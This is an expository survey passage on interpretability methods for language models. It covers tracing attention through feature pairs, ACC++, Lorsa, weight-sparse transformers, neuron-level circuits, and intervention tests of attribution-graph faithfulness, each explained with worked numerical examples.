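Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention by looking at the features on both tokens. Leaving out scaling, a head's attention score for two tokens is:

score = qᵀ W k

Here q is the residual stream at the token that attends, k is the stream at the token it may attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. An SAE can write q and k as sums of features, a constant and an error, so multiplying them out gives a separate term for each pair of features:

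term(i, j) = aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Feature i is on the query side, with activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and feature j is on the key side. Suppose the second "Aunt" has a feature with an activation of 2. On "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3, and a feature for first names has an activation of 1. If the weights between the "Aunt" feature and these two features are 0.5 and 0.2, the terms are 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the head attends to "Sally" mainly because it is the name of an aunt.

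The number of terms grows with the product of the sizes of the two feature sets. If 100 features are active on each token, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every combination of an attending token and an attended one. A ten-token prompt has 55 such combinations, which makes 550,000 feature pairs per head. Researchers therefore need to know which heads and tokens are worth examining.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

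An edge between two transcoder features can pass through a chain of heads in different layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can, at each layer, go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all. That gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes, before counting the tokens it could visit on the way.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Their graph has edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge can pass through at most one head at a time. The procedure has four steps:

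1. Build an attribution graph from the SAE features.
2. For an edge between two tokens, calculate each head's contribution, called its head loading. This depends on how well the head's OV circuit connects the two features and how much attention it pays. If two heads connect them equally well but have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the loading of the first is six times as large.
3. Take the heads with the largest loadings, split their attention scores into pairs of features, and rank the pairs by size.
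4. Change a feature only in the QK circuits of those heads, then check whether their attention and the model's answer change as expected.

The drawback is that edges through an MLP can change from prompt to prompt, as in other SAE feature circuits. The team also tried learning features for the attention layers, but the errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

### What the pairs revealed

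On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graphs show both halves of the induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the previous word because a first-name feature on "Sally" matches a title feature on "Aunt". These heads copy the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles, and retrieve "Sally".

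To test this, the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the important heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They suspect they had to change so many because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

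Several kinds of match can contribute to one attention score. For example, if the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later says "Aunt Mary", the model completes it with "Sue". Features for "Mary" match a feature for the token after "Mary", features for names of aunts and uncles match each other, and each kind of match contributes to the score independently.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. The researchers supported this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. However, they couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from the question.

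The team found a more surprising mechanism when it asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads, which the team calls concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together. Others, called discordance heads, do this when the two don't fit. Yellow raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while red has the opposite effect. The team found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow", as one might expect.

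Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they match a feature for numbers separated by 5 with the "5" in the question, again without clear evidence that the model calculates the sum first. A graph without the QK step would not have shown this mechanism, because the features passed from "banana" to later tokens are much the same in both colour prompts and differ mainly in which heads carry them.

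These are selected case studies from one model, and they explain attention scores more directly than attention weights. A score of 3 gives a token 95% of the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but 50% if the competitor also scores 3. The method can calculate the pairs for every competing token, including pairs that reduce attention, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. The team also left the effect of token positions for future work, although when a text mentions several aunts, the model presumably has to find the most recent match.

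### Tracing attention from a head's weights

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without training an SAE or transcoder. Their method, ACC++, applies singular value decomposition to the matrix W from the attention score. This splits the matrix into pairs of directions:

score = Σ σₙ (q · uₙ)(k · wₙ)

The direction uₙ is on the query side, wₙ is its partner on the key side, and σₙ is the strength of their connection. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this decomposition to trace connections between heads in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. ACC++ works as follows:

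1. Choose a head and two tokens that it connects.
2. Split the residual stream at each token into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings.
3. Measure each output along each direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal affects the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove the signals with the largest effects until the weight falls below a chosen threshold. The removed signals become the edges into this head.

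Suppose a pair of directions has a strength of 2, and the residual stream at the attended token has a component of 1 along the key-side direction. If an earlier head contributes 1.2 on the query side and an MLP contributes 0.3, they add 2.4 and 0.6 to the score, respectively. Unlike the pairs of SAE features, the signals are ranked by their effect after the softmax, so the ranking accounts for competing tokens.

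The search starts with the components that directly affect the answer and repeats these steps for each earlier head it reaches. It needs only one forward pass, with no replacement model, patching or counterfactual prompt. The table compares its graphs on the indirect object task with those from ACC, an earlier version of the method. The last column gives the share of ACC++ signals that a language model could describe better than chance.

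| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The graphs are much smaller, especially for Gemma-2 2B, but only about a third of that model's signals passed the test. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since a description only has to fit a signal's strongest examples more often than it fits random ones. Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions as suggestive.

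A signal can still explain how a head picks out a token, which a list of heads does not. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover in GPT-2 small uses this signal to attend to that name. The same name mover relies on different signals when the order of the names changes.

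ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. If an MLP computed that Dallas is in Texas, an ACC++ graph could show a later head using the MLP's output, but not how the MLP produced it. ACC++ also selects signals for their effect on attention, so its edges may not explain the content that the heads move. Transcoder graphs handle both MLP computation and this content better, so the two methods are complementary.

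### Attention in the tools of 2026

The methods above keep the model's own heads, but a head may not be the right unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that move information between tokens using a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads.

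In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these behaviours with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa replaces an attention layer with a sparse set of simpler heads, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. In an early test, He and colleagues replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer and recovered a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

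Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that builds such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with both Lorsa nodes and transcoder features. For each Lorsa node, the tool lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention, so users can see why it attended to a particular token. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed the method, calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. Adding Lorsa could make attention much easier to trace, but it also adds a second learned approximation, whose mechanism may differ from the original model's.

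Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead, training GPT-2 further to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping its loss close to the original (3.50 compared with 3.48). Only 0.22% of the connections remained active. Fewer heads then contribute to each edge of an attribution graph, so the edges are easier to explain. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model.

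### Features that stay off

A feature can matter because something kept it from activating. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for familiar people and questions with known answers can suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. The graph shows the path that leads to basketball but not why the model answered instead of declining.

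The researchers found the missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining features active on at least one of the two prompts. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 3 from the rest of the prompt and −4 from features that respond to Michael Jordan. Its total is −1, so it stays off. With Michael Batkin, the −4 is absent, so the total is 3 and the feature activates. Adding this feature to the Jordan graph then shows that the Michael Jordan features suppress it.

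This comparison works only if a researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. A researcher can also add a suspected feature to the graph directly, but that requires a hypothesis, and one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed. Checking every inactive feature isn't practical when there are tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on, though this would miss a feature that two others suppress if either is enough to keep it off. In a later joint post, Lindsey and colleagues still list finding the important suppressive edges as an open problem.

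### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

A graph for one prompt may contain rules that apply only to similar prompts. For example, the joint post describes a GPT-2 graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in which one feature activates only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and promotes larger numbers. To understand how the model handles other years, a researcher needs connections that don't depend on this prompt.

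For two CLT features, the simplest prompt-independent weight is:

V(s → t) = (Σ d(ℓ)) · e

The vectors d(ℓ) are those that the earlier feature s writes before the later feature t reads, and e is the direction that t reads, as in the edge weights of an attribution graph. This weight includes only contributions through the residual stream at a single token, because contributions through attention heads change with the attention patterns.

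These weights in principle give a single graph for all inputs, but interference makes most of it hard to read. Because of superposition, the directions of different features overlap, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. These interference weights don't affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

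Their main correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active:

adjusted weight = V(s → t) × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is an average over many tokens of text. Suppose the game feature has activations of 1 and 3 on two tokens and is inactive everywhere else. A frisbee feature has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2 on both tokens, so its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1. An unrelated feature has a weight of 3 but is inactive on both tokens, so its adjusted weight is 0.

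The adjustment made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it can also give a high rank to a connection with a tiny original weight, just because the two features are often active together. Conversely, if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0 however strong the suppression is.

### The addition study

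Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that a particular task uses. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 prompts. The main features active at the "=" sign fall into three types:

| Type | What it responds to | Examples for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | One of the numbers being added | A number ending in 9; a number near 30 |
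| Lookup-table | A combination of the two numbers | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | A property of the total | The total ends in 5; the total is about 92 |

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the total. A last digit of 5 and a total of about 92 are enough to determine the answer, 95.

The lookup-table features are there because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the operands. Suppose a feature adds one number for each operand to get its input, and activates if that input is above a threshold. To detect totals of 5, it should activate for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The inputs for the first two add up to the same amount as those for the last two, because both pairs use the same operands. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the last two must be as well.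 With an intermediate step, one feature can detect 1 + 4, another can detect 2 + 3, and a later feature can respond to either.

Interventions on the model were largely consistent with these paths. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

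To build a more general graph, the team kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and calculated the prompt-independent weights between them. Most of the connections were now interpretable. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This restriction helped because it removed features for unrelated subjects, which could only add interference.

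This is probably the best example of a graph that explains more than one prompt, but it may still misrepresent how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. They argue that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into many separate lookup-table features. The argument about totals of 5 also applies to the model's own neurons, so the model needs some intermediate step, but that step need not be a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly consistent with the trigonometric account, but acknowledge that the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

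The graph also covers a single task in a fixed format, and its weights don't explain how attention brings the operands to the "=" sign. Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues found the prompt-independent connections mostly hard to understand. The exceptions included connections from features for specific kinds of harm to a set of features for harmful requests.

Including attention would require a weight for every pair of features through every head, and a way to predict where each head will attend. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates from the weights how strongly a head would connect any SAE feature on the query side to any on the key side, then applies a softmax across features to estimate how the head would divide its attention. A real head divides its attention among tokens, each with many active features, so these estimates can't predict its attention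 pattern on a particular prompt. They also cover only one head at a time, while many behaviours, including induction, depend on heads in several layers.

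## Using neurons or sparse models instead of a trained dictionary

SAEs and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and they leave part of the model's activity in error nodes. Researchers can avoid both problems by building circuits from the model's own neurons, although most had assumed that neurons were too hard to interpret. They can also train a new model with very few connections, which makes its neurons easier to understand.

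### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement tests from *Sparse Feature Circuits* on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They did so with several kinds of unit, including SAE features from the public Llama Scope set. For each kind of unit and each of the four tests, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set units outside the circuit to their mean values and evaluated the circuit on 40 other pairs.

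Earlier comparisons found that neuron circuits were much larger than feature circuits, but they treated the MLP's outputs as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, taken before the MLP's second matrix (the down-projection). With integrated gradients as the scoring method, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

Suppose, for example, that the activation of a plural-noun neuron rises from 0 to 2, and the down-projection writes it in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every entry of the MLP's output then changes by 1 or −1, so a circuit made of output entries needs four units to carry the information that one neuron carries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, and each also contains contributions from thousands of other neurons.

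Arora and colleagues suggest that concepts are more likely to align with single neurons than with single entries of the MLP's output, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Their attribution scores are consistent with this, since neurons had more extreme scores than the other units and fewer of them were needed to reach the same total effect.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to RelP, which freezes parts of the nonlinear operations during the backward pass, closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. Part of the SAEs' earlier advantage therefore came from how researchers had scored the neurons.

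Neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All of these models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers. Arora and colleagues speculate that gating lets a model represent more concepts without activating more neurons. If so, neurons may work less well as units in older models such as GPT-2.

A circuit of 200 neurons may have so many connections that it is hard to read. In a separate test, the team ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

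### Scoring neurons without a counterfactual

Researchers can't always write a matching counterfactual for behaviour they find in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues therefore also scored neurons using only the original prompts. They multiplied a neuron's whole activation by its RelP coefficient, rather than multiplying the change in activation between two prompts. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on both prompts and a coefficient of 0.2, its paired score is 0 and its unpaired score is 0.6.

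Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Both results held with mean and zero ablation. The method can therefore work without paired prompts. But the sentences still followed templates, and the metric still compared the correct verb form with the counterfactual one, so the test doesn't show that the method works on ordinary text.

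### Dallas and Austin in neurons

The same team looked for the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers used descriptions written by a language model to pick out 23 with especially meaningful labels, then sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those in the earlier graph, even though that graph came from a different model and used a different kind of unit.

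To test the groups, the team multiplied the activations in each one by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

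These interventions are good evidence because they act on the original model rather than a replacement. But the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers knew from the earlier work which groups to look for. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

The team had similar success with addition. For each possible last digit of a sum, they found a neuron whose attribution scores clearly distinguished sums with that digit from the rest. They searched for these neurons using the correct digits, so the result doesn't show that someone reading a neuron graph would have noticed them.

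### Small circuits and readable units

Ameisen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero, trying many thresholds, and compared the remaining neurons with transcoder features. Their measures included reconstruction error, the number of active units, and two interpretability scores from a language model. Both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure.

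The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

| | Arora and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How few units preserve one behaviour? | How well can a few readable units stand in for the MLPs? |
| Neurons left out | Set to their means | Set to zero |
| Measure | Difference between two verb logits | Reconstruction error and interpretability |
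| Result | Neurons about equal to SAE features | Transcoder features better |

Thresholding puts neurons at a disadvantage because many small contributions can add up to a large part of the output. Suppose ten strongly active neurons contribute 10 in total to an output, and 1,000 weakly active ones contribute 0.01 each. A threshold that removes the weak neurons also removes half of the output. If the weak neurons contribute the same amount on every sentence, setting them to their means loses nothing, and a circuit for subject-verb agreement can leave them out. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report results for the simpler alternative of tracing a graph through all the neurons.

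A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Another has an automatically generated description about qualities or categories, but the researchers concluded from examples that it responds to plural nouns. Neurons can locate a behaviour as efficiently as SAE features and still take more work to interpret.

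### Locating a causal variable

The MIB benchmark tests whether researchers can find a quantity that a model is supposed to compute, such as the carried 1 in an addition. In 17 + 25, the last digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a set of units holds the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

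Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select either ordinary dimensions of the residual stream or SAE features. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses a proposed algorithm to learn new directions for a variable. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the algorithm predicted, averaged over layers. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions.

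| Variable | Model | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 74% | 88% |
| Position of the answer | Gemma-2-2B | 63% | 54% | 76% |
| Position of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 55% | 74% |
| Carried 1 | Gemma-2-2B | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Carried 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 38% | 54% |

SAE features did no better than ordinary dimensions on any of these averages, and often did worse. This weakens the claim that SAEs recover the variables a model uses, at least for these tasks and public SAEs. The scores for the carry may instead be low because the models don't add numbers by carrying.

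However, the result provides little evidence about MLP neurons. The benchmark uses "neuron" for one dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it. The dimensions in this table belong to the residual stream, where a single entry has no special role. The score also doesn't measure whether a person could interpret the selected units, and interpretability is one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

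### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

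Each node in the circuits is a single neuron, a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a single entry that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight. The researchers wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, with nodes outside the circuit fixed at their average over the training text.

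These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted the training text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
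2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last token, where it promotes the matching closing quote.

Unlike a basic attribution graph, this circuit explains where the head attends and covers the whole task. Its neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find this mechanism without prompts designed for it.

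### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the earlier tokens, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. This suggests the model should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens.

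The researchers confirmed that the complete model often closes long nested lists with too few brackets. They could also make it add a bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Successfully predicting new mistakes is stronger evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on the prompts used to find it.

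The bracket circuit is more complex than its simplified description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description omits 59 other units with another 1,217 connections. The team removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type.

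Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test of faithfulness. In that test, replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect the task. Their main test uses only the node's average value as the replacement.

### What sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

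Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because those weights can go in more places. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists scale and compute as open problems for the method.

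### Connecting sparse and dense models

Since most useful models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model and bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. They trained both to match the dense model's predictions when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

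A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, changing a node for quote type to its single-quote value steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. Changing a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon raised the probability of a colon less steeply.

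These tests show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same circuit. Both tests also used small four-layer models. A bridge is a learned approximation, like an SAE, so it brings back some of the uncertainty that training a sparse model was meant to avoid. The team suggests covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to make the method practical for larger models.

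### Reading single weights

In a project called Weightpedia, described by Lin and colleagues, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have begun to study the sparse model's individual weights. They set one weight to zero at a time and measure how much the model's predictions change. They aim to write a simple rule, such as a short Python function, that predicts when each weight matters.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a paper from the project, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models. The comparison included a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, with Pythia-70M as a dense control. A weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining single weights doesn't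 by itself explain how they work together.

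## Testing an attribution graph against the original model

An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the local replacement model it describes may respond differently to an internal change. For example, if a researcher suppresses the Texas features, the replacement model might stop outputting "Austin" while the original still produces it through a different computation. Mechanistic faithfulness, which is distinct from a subgraph's faithfulness score, is the extent to which the two models respond alike to such changes.

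### How to test a path

Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A to feature B, then to feature C and the output. A researcher can test it in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record the logits and the activations of all three features.
2. Run it again with A changed. To move A's activation from 4 to −4, add −8 times its decoder vector to the MLP output. To inject a feature that was inactive, add a positive multiple of its decoder vector.
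3. Let the later layers recompute, then use the transcoder's encoder to read the new activations of B and C.
4. Compare the changes in B, C and the output with those the graph predicts.
5. Repeat the test with control features, such as random ones from the same layers.

Cross-layer features complicate the second step. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the original model may have produced the layer 3 part from the layer 2 part, so changing both in one run could count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs once, and hold them fixed within it, so only later MLPs respond to the change. They also keep the attention patterns from the normal run, so the test can't show whether the change would have redirected attention.

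This design can almost never refute a direct link from A to B, because A's effect on B depends on A's decoder vector and B's encoder vector, which also determine the weight of the edge between them. Checking whether C and the output respond as predicted is a stronger test.

In the acronym graph, the team set the features for each word to the opposite of their normal values. This weakened the features for the matching initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA". In the Michael Jordan graph, suppressing either the Jordan features or the general sports features strongly affected the "basketball" logit and affected the other group less, as one would expect from two parallel paths.

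Some steps required larger interventions. Reversing the group that promotes A as the second letter barely changed the answer, but multiplying its activation by −5 changed it. This group contains only one feature, whereas the group for D as the first letter contains six. Ameisen and colleagues often have to use such large changes, and suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Large changes also move the model further from its normal states, so their success is weaker evidence of what the model normally does.

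Controls help show whether any sufficiently strong change would have worked. In their experiments on US state capitals, Birardi and Paulo compared each labelled group of features with a random group that had the same number of features in each layer. They searched for the best strength and combination of the random features in the same way as for the labelled ones. The labelled groups succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen for their high influence. Attention was free to change in these experiments, which makes the successes more convincing.

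### How often the predictions hold

To test their graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the graphs' influence scores, which cover all paths between two features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a high influence score and no ablation effect, or the reverse.

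This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other. However, the comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't show that the graphs correctly distinguish features that support each other from features that suppress each other. The pairs presumably also include directly connected features, for which some agreement is almost guaranteed.

In a stricter test, the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on their internal states at each later layer. They used two measures:

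- Cosine similarity compares the direction of the two effects and ignores their size. It is 1 if the directions are the same.
- Normalised error also reflects differences in size. If a change moves the original's state by (2, 0) and the replacement's by (4, 0), the cosine similarity is 1, but the normalised squared error is also 1, as large as if the replacement hadn't responded at all.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. As the errors compounded over later layers, the direction became gradually less accurate, while the size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is partly responsible. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement still divides by the old one.

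Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they reconstruct the model's activations more accurately. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' normalised error was lower after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers.

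The interventions in the team's case studies were much coarser, which may explain why many succeeded despite these results. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked whether later groups rose or fell. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. If five ranges lowered a logit by 1%, 0%, 3%, 30% and 2%, they would report 30%, even though the other four had little effect. The team acknowledges that a graph makes much finer predictions than these tests can check. Ideally, it would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

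### How a cross-layer feature can hide a step

Testing one feature may not be enough, as the Copenhagen prompt shows. An exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared only in the per-layer graph. If the original model contains that exchange, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

Suppressing the merged Copenhagen feature wouldn't show whether the exchange exists, because "Denmark" should become less likely either way. A better test would be to erase the Copenhagen information partway through the model and check whether the later Denmark features weaken.

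CLT training can favour this kind of omission. Suppose one solution uses a Copenhagen feature and a later Denmark feature, each with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1. Another uses a single early feature, also with an activation of 1, that writes both vectors to different layers. Joined together, these vectors have a length of √2. With the constants in the CLT's sparsity penalty set to 1, the single feature has a penalty of tanh(1.41) = 0.89, while the two features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. If both solutions reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature, which leaves out the Denmark step.

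*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model's behaviour without reproducing its mechanism. In a small model that computes a logical function by a known method, the CLT replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step paths. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Without a known mechanism for comparison, such a disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

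### A transcoder that memorises an input

A transcoder for a single layer can also learn the wrong mechanism, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed with a network that computes absolute values. The network handles each entry of its input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For an input of −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. The training inputs were lists of numbers, each either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part.

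Olah then made one particular input, p, appear 5% of the time. Its first three entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs the whole of it:

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. The original network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network hadn't. The sparsity penalty favoured this because the memorised solution needs only one active feature for p, while the correct solution needs three. Memorising features became more common as Olah increased either the repetition or the sparsity penalty.

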